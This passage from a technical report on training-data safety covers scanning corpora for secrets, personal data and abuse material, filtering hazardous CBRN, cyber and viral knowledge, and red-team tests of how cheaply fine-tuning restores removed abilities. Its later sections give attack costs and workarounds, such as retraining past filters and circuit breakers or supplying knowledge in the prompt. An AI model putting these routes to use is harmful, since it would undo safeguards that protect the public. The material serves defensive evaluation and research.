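Here p is each distinct character's share of the string. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols usually scores about 4.8. A cut-off of 4.5 would separate them, but it would also flag harmless strings such as encoded images, and it would miss most passwords a person could remember.

A scanner can also try each key to see whether it works. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports such a test on the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. TruffleHog, the scanner made by Leon's company, searched 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages and counted a secret only if its service accepted it. It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970.

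Trying each key removes nearly all the false positives, but it doesn't show how many secrets the scanner missed. Leon found far more apparent secrets that the scanner had not verified. A red team should get legal advice before copying this method, because it involves using other people's credentials.

About 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page, which matters because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. A single key for the mapping service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

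Despite the title, Leon scanned the raw archive, not DeepSeek's own corpus. Many of the keys were in the HTML and JavaScript behind the pages, which developers usually discard when they extract the readable text. At the archive's rate, about 21 million of the example's 20 billion documents would contain a working secret, but text extraction should make that number much lower. Source code needs a more careful scan because developers train on all of it, including any keys programmers left in it.

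The best response to finding a working key is to get it revoked, which also protects its owner from anyone else who has the archive. Leon's company worked with the services most affected to revoke several thousand keys. Leon suspects that even invalid keys do some harm by teaching models to write passwords directly into code.

### Personal data

Scanners for personal data combine patterns, such as the format of a phone number, with named-entity recognition, in which a model labels the names of people and places in text. Some patterns have a built-in check. For example, the last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a scanner can reject nine out of ten random numbers of the right length.

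Hong and colleagues used such a tool, Microsoft's Presidio, to audit DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion web images with captions. In April 2025 they took a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples, and extracted any text in the images. They searched this text and the captions with Presidio and keywords, then checked flagged samples by hand. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and possible financial numbers in about 1,800, but many flags were wrong. For example, some supposed account numbers were random digits.

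The real finds included credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. For résumés, Hong and colleagues recorded each step of the search:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search finds a possible résumé or cover letter | 3,770 |
| Image still downloads | 3,634 |
| Document is legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| Details match a real person's online profile | 168 |

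Only 22% of the downloaded images passed the legibility check, so a filter based only on the keywords would mostly delete images other than legible résumés. The researchers estimate from the 168 confirmed cases that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people they could find online. The true number of résumés is probably higher, since the keywords missed some and many people have no public profile.

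The audit also tested the face blurring that CommonPool's download software applies by default. The software uses a detector that its creators had measured at 90.5% recall (the share of real faces it finds) and 75.9% precision (the share of its detections that are real faces). Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 random samples. It found faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. That implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the whole dataset. Most of these faces are tiny, so the number of people a stranger could recognise is much smaller.

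A scan also has to cover each file's metadata, because a team that looked only at captions and pictures would miss the personal details stored there. About 102,000 of the sampled images had location tags, and in a random subset of these, 28.6% gave precise coordinates. Some also named the photographer.

Whether a developer may keep personal data depends on which law applies. The European Union's data protection law covers personal information even when it is public, and requires a legal basis for using it. California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. A résumé that someone posted for employers is a hard case under either law, because the person agreed to its use in hiring but the developer wants to use it to train a model.

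### Confidential and classified documents

US classified documents normally carry a marking such as "SECRET" at the top and bottom of each page and a short code before each paragraph. A scanner can search for these markings and for other labels such as "attorney-client privileged". It can also check the corpus's sources against a list of sites known for publishing leaks, and the files' hashes against those of documents that have already leaked.

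A search for markings can flag harmless documents and miss real leaks. Novels, training manuals and declassified files contain markings, while software that removes repeated headers from web pages can delete them from a leaked document. The paragraph codes are more likely to survive because they are part of the main text. Many companies also add a confidentiality notice to every email, so a search for "confidential" would flag a huge amount of routine correspondence. Hong and colleagues and Leon did not look for classified text, and there is little public evidence on how well these searches work. A developer would need to test the searches on invented documents with realistic markings, including some with the headers removed.

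In the United States, a classified document remains classified after it leaks. Reviewers who find a file they suspect is classified should therefore stop reading, restrict access to it and pass it to the company's lawyers. They should not paste it into a language model to ask whether it is genuine, since that would create another copy.

### Child sexual abuse material

A developer can search for known abuse images without looking at them. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images they have already identified. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or slightly altered copies. Neither can find a new image, so developers also use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to be abusive.

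*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used all three methods to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, and also searched for images similar to known CSAM. LAION-5B is a collection of 5.8 billion image links, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. The study found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media. The nonprofit that created the dataset withdrew it.

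LAION (2024) reports that it cleaned the dataset by comparing it with 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations and more from Thiel. It was able to remove 2,236 links without opening any of them because it had computed a hash for every image in 2023 to protect against the poisoning attacks that Carlini and colleagues had described.

LAION's count doesn't refute claims that the dataset had many thousands of such links, although LAION argues that it does. Exact hashes miss altered copies and images that nobody has reported, and Thiel had already found more suspected cases than LAION removed. The cleaned version is still safer than the count suggests, because LAION also removed about 65 million samples, or about 29,000 for every link matched by hash, that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords.

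The largest later finding came from Amazon, whose AI division sent 1.1 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) states that none contained information NCMEC could act on. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Amazon as saying that it removed the material before training and that its deliberately broad matching produced "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon did not give the percentage, so nobody outside the company can tell how much abuse material its data contained.

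If a matcher wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, it would produce 58,000 false matches in a dataset the size of LAION-5B, about 26 for each link that LAION removed. Amazon has human reviewers verify matches in its consumer photo service.

Journalists and politicians also misread the reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had reported no AI-generated images, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, but NCMEC's form had a single box for anything involving generative AI. Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 made up 78% of those with the box ticked. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes.

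Amazon told Bloomberg that it didn't have the details investigators needed because of how it had obtained the data. A developer can avoid this by storing the web address and download date of every image. It also needs these records to trace poisoned data.

Other developers have found much less. The Star reports that Google and OpenAI found and reported potential abuse material in training data, while Anthropic scans for it but has had none to report. Meta also scans but would not say whether it had found any. In January 2026 an NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as "a handful", but by the end of March NCMEC had counted more than 12,000 for 2025. A low number can mean clean data or a weak scan, and it is hard to tell which unless the company also publishes how it searched.

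### Who may lawfully test for abuse material

Red teams usually test a filter with examples of what it should catch. Testing a filter for child sexual abuse images this way would require material that is illegal to possess in most countries, and good intentions may not protect a red team from prosecution. US companies that find suspected material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

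Testing whether a model can generate such images has the same problem, because a successful test creates one. In November 2025 the UK Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed a legal defence for people who test whether AI models can generate child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Ministers would authorise testers under strict conditions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

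The bill became law on April 29, 2026, but only some of it was in force by the end of June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The testing defence protects no one until ministers make regulations. Parliament must approve these in draft, according to a UK government policy paper. Before testing anything, a developer therefore needs to check that regulations exist and cover its staff.

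The same law creates an offence of making, adapting or possessing a program for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and "will not criminalise AI developers". A red team that fine-tuned a model to test how easily someone could make it generate such images might still fall within the offence's wording unless ministers had authorised the work.

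The defence is also for testing technology, so a developer shouldn't rely on it to keep real abuse images found in a corpus. The developer can test much of its scanning system without such images. The red team can add the hashes of harmless photographs to a test list, plant resized and compressed copies in the data, and count how many the system finds. This tests the hash matching but not the classifiers, which only an organisation with legal access to real material can evaluate properly.

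### Removal, redaction, deduplication and private training

Deleting a document before training is the simplest remedy, and the only acceptable one for abuse images, but it has to include every copy. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a document that someone had apparently posted on their own social media account. CommonPool had collected it from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the number from the dataset. People had also downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times by the time of the audit, and those copies are corrected only if their owners apply the correction.

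Deleting every document that mentions a person would remove most of the corpus, so developers redact personal data instead, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder. Redaction only removes the data that the scanner finds, and the surrounding text can still identify someone. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that when developers remove some personal information, the model may memorise more of what is left. A canary test should therefore use the redacted corpus and include some canaries in a form that the scanner is likely to miss.

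Deduplication reduces memorisation without requiring anyone to recognise a secret. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. As with poisoned comments, the software has to compare passages rather than whole documents, or it will miss repeated secrets like the WalkScore key. Deduplication also doesn't protect secrets that appear only once, some of which a large model can memorise.

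Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model. The training software caps the size of the adjustment from each example and adds random noise to the total. For any possible result of training, this guarantees that

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and a smaller ε means stronger protection. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with ε at 2, so including a passage can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4. Google found no detectable memorisation, but estimated that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

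The guarantee also weakens quickly when a secret is repeated. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens. If a secret appears in ten passages, ε grows from 2 to 20 and the limit rises from 7.4 to nearly 500 million, which is too high to give meaningful protection. In practice, the noise usually protects secrets better than the guarantee implies. In the 2019 canary experiments, even very weak settings greatly reduced exposure.

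No developer is likely to accept a five-year setback for a model the size of the example. Private training is more practical for fine-tuning on a small, sensitive dataset such as customer records, because the model has already learned its general skills from other data.

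## Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

Knowledge that would help someone build a weapon usually looks like ordinary science, so it is harder to recognise by its format than a password. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at harmful biology tasks. Data filtering removes such text from the corpus before training. The developer has to decide how to separate useful text from hazardous text, apply that decision to billions of documents, and then check that filtering reduced the model's hazardous knowledge.

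### How a filtering pipeline works

The developer begins with a written definition of the hazard. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built around a "constitution" for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The definition should also name the related subjects that the model must still learn. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazard and tried to remove the model's knowledge of it without damaging its knowledge of biology.

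Developers next collect labelled examples of hazardous and harmless text to train and test a classifier. Ready-made collections are rare, so developers often have a language model write or label the examples.

Software then makes a first pass over the whole corpus with a list of terms or a small classifier, which uses little compute, and sends the documents it flags to a stronger classifier. If the first pass flags 5% of the example's 20 billion documents, a 14-billion-parameter judge has to process 1 billion of them, which would take about 19,500 chip-hours instead of 390,000. As in a two-stage search for poison, a document that the first pass misses never reaches the judge.

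The classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

The developer then adds other text to replace what was removed, so that a comparison between filtered and unfiltered models does not mix the effect of the filter with the effect of having less data. For the example run, the amount of missing text would matter much less than its subject. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, training on 10% fewer tokens raises the loss by only about 0.001.

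Finally, the developer trains two models from scratch that differ only in the filter, and tests both models on the hazard, neighbouring subjects and unrelated ones. The models must be large enough to learn something about the hazard if their training data covers it. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical exam questions to show any effect of filtering, so they compared those models by their loss on medical text.

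### Anthropic's experiment with weapons knowledge

Anthropic compared several ways to recognise CBRN content.

| Classifier | How it recognised hazardous text | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Low enough to scan the whole corpus |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to flag text that violated the constitution | Too high to scan the whole corpus |
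| Loss comparison | Text that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted much better after training on hazardous documents, or with some in its prompt | High, since it uses the same model |
| FastText | Patterns of words and adjacent word pairs | Orders of magnitude below the small model |
| Name matching | A high density of names from a list of hazardous terms | Lowest |

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the model trained only to be helpful wrote the hazardous ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

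They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The prompted classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored highest at 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full corpus was too expensive, so the researchers scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step and name matching in parallel.

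The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of training examples. The fine-tuned classifier worked best on its own. At Anthropic's chosen cut-off of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Performance did not drop significantly in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy.

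Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. Guessing on a test with four options scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered one 5.8 points above it. The share that remained was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

and the filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. If the two margins are independent, the true reduction is probably between about 28% and 39%.

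Subtracting the guesses is the right way to measure knowledge, but reporting the result as a percentage reduction makes a small change sound large. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, the unfiltered model could answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered one 7.7%. The experiment is decent evidence that filtering can work without obvious side effects on a model with very little knowledge of the hazard. It doesn't show whether the same filter would remove a third of a frontier model's hazardous knowledge.

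### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

The filter stopped working when the prompted classifier was added as a second step. The resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, even though this classifier had performed best in the comparison on synthetic documents.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A synthetic document was a tidy answer to an exam question, while a real one might be a long forum thread with a single dangerous paragraph. They also suggest that the boundary between hazardous and safe content is too subtle to convey in a prompt, whereas the fine-tuned classifier could learn it from examples. The order of the steps may also have contributed, because if the prompted classifier reviewed only what the first classifier had flagged, it could return documents to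 the corpus but couldn't catch any that the first had missed.

As with poisoned data, a classifier that does well on a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in a corpus where hazardous text is rare. The researchers read samples of the text their filter flagged and found that they matched the content it was meant to catch. This checks for false alarms but can't show how much hazardous text the filter missed.

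A red team should therefore ask for the classifier's results on real documents that people have labelled, including some that the filter passed. The developer should choose which filter to use based on the results from the paired models.

### Filtering individual tokens

Document filters keep or remove whole documents, so if an article about farming has one hazardous sentence on disease, the developer has to lose the article or keep the sentence. A model can learn a surprising amount from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

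Rathi and Radford filtered tokens instead. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They found 600 features related to medicine in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with a weaker signal, so all of "insert the catheter" counted, not just "catheter".

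This method takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus. The researchers used it to label a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" is a medical term or a computer security term. Its F1 on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model. A classifier of this size could scan the example's 20 trillion tokens for less than 0.1% of the training compute.

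There are two ways to remove a flagged token. Loss masking keeps the token in the model's context but does not train the model to predict it. Full removal masks the loss and also replaces the token with a blank marker, which hides more from the model but leaves gaps in the text.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For each filtered model, they calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering made training on medicine about 30 times less efficient, and token removal made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. The second figure warrants caution because it appears to depend on extending the trend beyond the range they trained. If every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest used roughly 870 times as much compute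 as the smallest.

The other tests also showed that filtering reduced medical ability. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models' answers to consumer health questions scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model's. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect other subjects. In a separate series of 521-million-parameter models, it reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

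Removing a subject from training data can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think that the token-filtered model only has to detect that a question contains unfamiliar material. That model was poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not expect it to refuse one hazardous subject and discuss another.

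When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter cut-off and a larger model, which could relearn the harmless material from the remaining text, but strict filters lowered performance in all areas. Labels for whole sentences or documents worked nearly as well for training the token classifier, which helps with subjects that lack a good set of features.

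Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their experiments are far from the real problem. They use medicine as a stand-in for weapons because models this small know too little about weapons to test. The models that supplied the labels were far more capable than the ones being trained, an advantage a frontier developer won't have. The classifier also looks for text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. The example run would use about 60,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the study. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at some size, if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

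### Cyberattack material and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison at a much larger scale. Its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 trained further with substantially more post-training compute, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the ability to security content in the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept its general coding tasks.

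Moonshot then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code with the software's usual protections on. Within three attempts, a version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for the original K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek.

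The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3, which was 47.7 points instead of 57.2. Practice at general programming may teach a model most of what it needs to attack a known flaw. Or K3 may have already learned a lot about hacking in its original pretraining, which the removals presumably did not reach because K3.1 Pro was built on K3. To distinguish these explanations, Moonshot would need another model with the security material filtered out from the beginning.

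Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that the public has had for at least three months, and that open models help organisations inspect their own old software. The argument about defenders is reasonable, but the comparison with closed models is weaker, because their developers can monitor customers and cut off an attacker, while Moonshot can do neither once people have the weights. A limit set relative to other models also rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger one. For a red team, a fixed score chosen before training would be a much better test of whether the filter worked well enough.

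### What other developers disclose

Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison with and without the removals. Rathi and Radford note that most frontier laboratories already use basic data filtering for safety, but a statement that a filter exists is little evidence of its effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining corpus. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work, and the developer relies on a separate round of post-training to teach the model safety principles.

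Some developers of biological models have excluded viral data from training. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that removing viral proteins left performance on other proteins largely intact. This kind of filtering is easier with biological databases than with web text, because database entries record which organism a sequence comes from, while web text has no similar label for weapons knowledge.

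### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

A developer can also train on the hazardous text and control where in the model the knowledge ends up, which is called knowledge localisation. Before training, the developer reserves a block of parameters for hazardous knowledge. During training, updates from text labelled hazardous go to that block, and updates from ordinary text go to the rest of the model. The developer deletes the block before release.

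The approach goes back to a 2024 method called gradient routing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a newer version, SGTM, by removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. SGTM kept more general knowledge than earlier variants did for the same loss of biology knowledge. Those variants had performed about as well as a weak filter and used more compute.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests GRAM, a method that gives each dual-use ability (one with both beneficial and harmful uses) its own module, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM only matched data filtering when all the hazardous text was labelled, but it removed the abilities far better than filtering when only part of the text was labelled. Partial labelling is the more realistic case, since every classifier misses something. A hazardous document that a filter misses trains the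 whole model. With GRAM, much of what that document teaches may still go to the module, because related knowledge is already there.

Localisation also produces two models from one training run, a reduced one for the public and a complete one for vetted users such as vaccine researchers. Anyone who steals the complete model also gets the hazardous module, a risk that training only on filtered data avoids. The developer has to choose between localisation and filtering before training, because the reserved parameters are part of the model's design.

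Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the corpus and also, at intervals during pretraining, train the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. In their tests, which used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, this made the medical knowledge harder to train back in than filtering alone did. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced performance on the text they wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

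### Lost science, inference and prompts

The most common objection to filtering is that it removes useful science. The measured losses are small. Anthropic's experiment found no significant loss, and token filtering caused a slight drop in biology. But both experiments relied partly on exam questions, and a model could pass a biology exam without the specialised knowledge a virologist needs, which is where dual-use material is concentrated. A red team should have specialists write questions about legitimate work close to the boundary and put them to both models in the pair. If the losses are serious, the developer can train the missing material back into a version for vetted users. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient because most of filtering's effect appears early in training.

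Another objection is that a capable model can work out what the filter removed. Whether it can depends largely on the hazard. A model can't deduce an arbitrary fact, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, but a good programmer can find a software flaw without having read about hacking. The Kimi result fits that distinction, though leftover knowledge from K3 may explain part of it. In medicine, the evidence so far goes against the objection, since filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. Those models could barely reason, however, so the trend is weak evidence about a model with 200 billion. A developer planning the example run should expect a filter to work better against specialised weapons facts than against hacking, and should test multi-step tasks as well as recall.

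Filtering does not stop a user from putting the missing knowledge in the prompt, or a model with a search tool from fetching it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that document filtering did not withstand this, while post-training safeguards did, so Rathi and Radford recommend using both. They add that a model without the knowledge has to read and reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This helps a developer who runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can switch the monitor off. A red team should therefore test a filtered open-weight model with a search tool and the relevant documents already in its prompt.

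## How much compute restores what was removed

Someone who downloads a model trained on filtered data can train it further on the subject that was filtered out. To measure how much compute or money it takes to restore an ability that a safeguard removed, a red team gives a tester the model's weights, relevant data and a fixed compute budget, and records when the ability returns. The result matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't stop people from training them or take them back. For a closed model, it matters mainly if someone steals the weights.

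### Measuring recovery

The team first has to decide what counts as recovery. Maiwald and colleagues use the point at which the filtered model scores as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A developer that tested its filter by comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model already has the second one. The tester can only score the model at intervals, so the result is a range between the last checkpoint where the ability was still missing and the first where it was back.

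A weak attack makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, so the tester should try several attacks. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, counted only the training settings that reached the target with the least data. Even then, the compute or data a tester measures is an upper limit on the amount needed to restore what was removed, because someone may find a method that needs less.

### A language model that resisted 10,000 steps

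In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous terms. The stronger version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage, whose data was more carefully chosen. The weaker version used a classifier to put back some of the flagged final-stage documents.

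The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but found that a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the options, on which the filtered models scored about as well as they would by guessing.

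The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Before any tampering, the two were about equally effective. They then trained the models on 305 million tokens of biology text in 10,000 parameter updates, or steps. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, while earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. An honest user who adapts a model to their own documents could therefore remove a post-training safeguard by accident.

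The filtered models could still use knowledge given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with the abstract in the prompt. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.

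The study tested only multiple-choice knowledge, in models that had not been post-trained into assistants. Its results also don't extend to every kind of harm, since models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

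### Converting FLOP to dollars

The cost of an attack in dollars is

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Maiwald and colleagues assume an H100 chip with a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, 34% utilisation and a price of $4 an hour. One chip-hour then supplies 1.21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $3.30.

The 305-million-token attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, which is 10.4 chip-hours, or about $42. Maiwald and colleagues reached a similar figure from the running time. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in the first version of their paper that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues attribute close to 10 chip-hours of this to a single run that adjusted every parameter, or $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than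 $100.

That conclusion assumes the models had recovered what was removed by the end of the attack, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models still resisted up to then. The $50 therefore covers only the attack they ran. Full recovery may cost somewhat more, though even an attack ten times as long would cost about $500. Running the filter took 80 H100 chips about a day and a half, or roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour, more than 200 times the price of the attack.

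### Viral proteins removed and restored

Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as other language models learn from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each, and removed viral proteins in nested tiers.

| Tier | What the filter removed | Share of sequences |
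|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on the unfiltered data and the two broadest tiers. Two narrower groups, dangerous pathogens and influenza A, were used only for testing.

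Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, the models had to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation with the measured ranking by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion, and made no significant difference at smaller sizes. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

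The loss was uneven, however. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. The filter made almost no difference on mutations in the family that includes influenza. A red team should measure each hazard separately, since a good average can hide one that the filter missed.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. The table shows how much compute was needed to restore each ability to the unfiltered model's level, and what that compute would cost using the conversion above.

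| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences, 10¹⁸ FLOP | Cost | Predicting mutation effects, 10¹⁸ FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The range for sequence prediction at 3 billion parameters is wide because the researchers scored that model at only four checkpoints. Recovery slightly worsened performance on other proteins. The researchers trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are less certain than they appear in the table. The scores measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody knows how to convert them into a risk of harm.

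### The exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3

Leaving out viral data weakened both the DNA model Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3-open. Evo 2, which trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, became worse at predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. ESM3-open's developers also removed select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that US law controls, as *Protein Set Transformer* notes. These exclusions made the model noticeably worse on virus benchmarks.

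Evo 2's exclusion is also cheap to reverse. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version on viral sequences but withheld one species. Within 0.72 chip-hours, about $3 at the same price, the model predicted the withheld species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. The training helped much less with more distant relatives. In one virus family, 2,000 steps of training on the other genera did not significantly change how well the model predicted the withheld genus.

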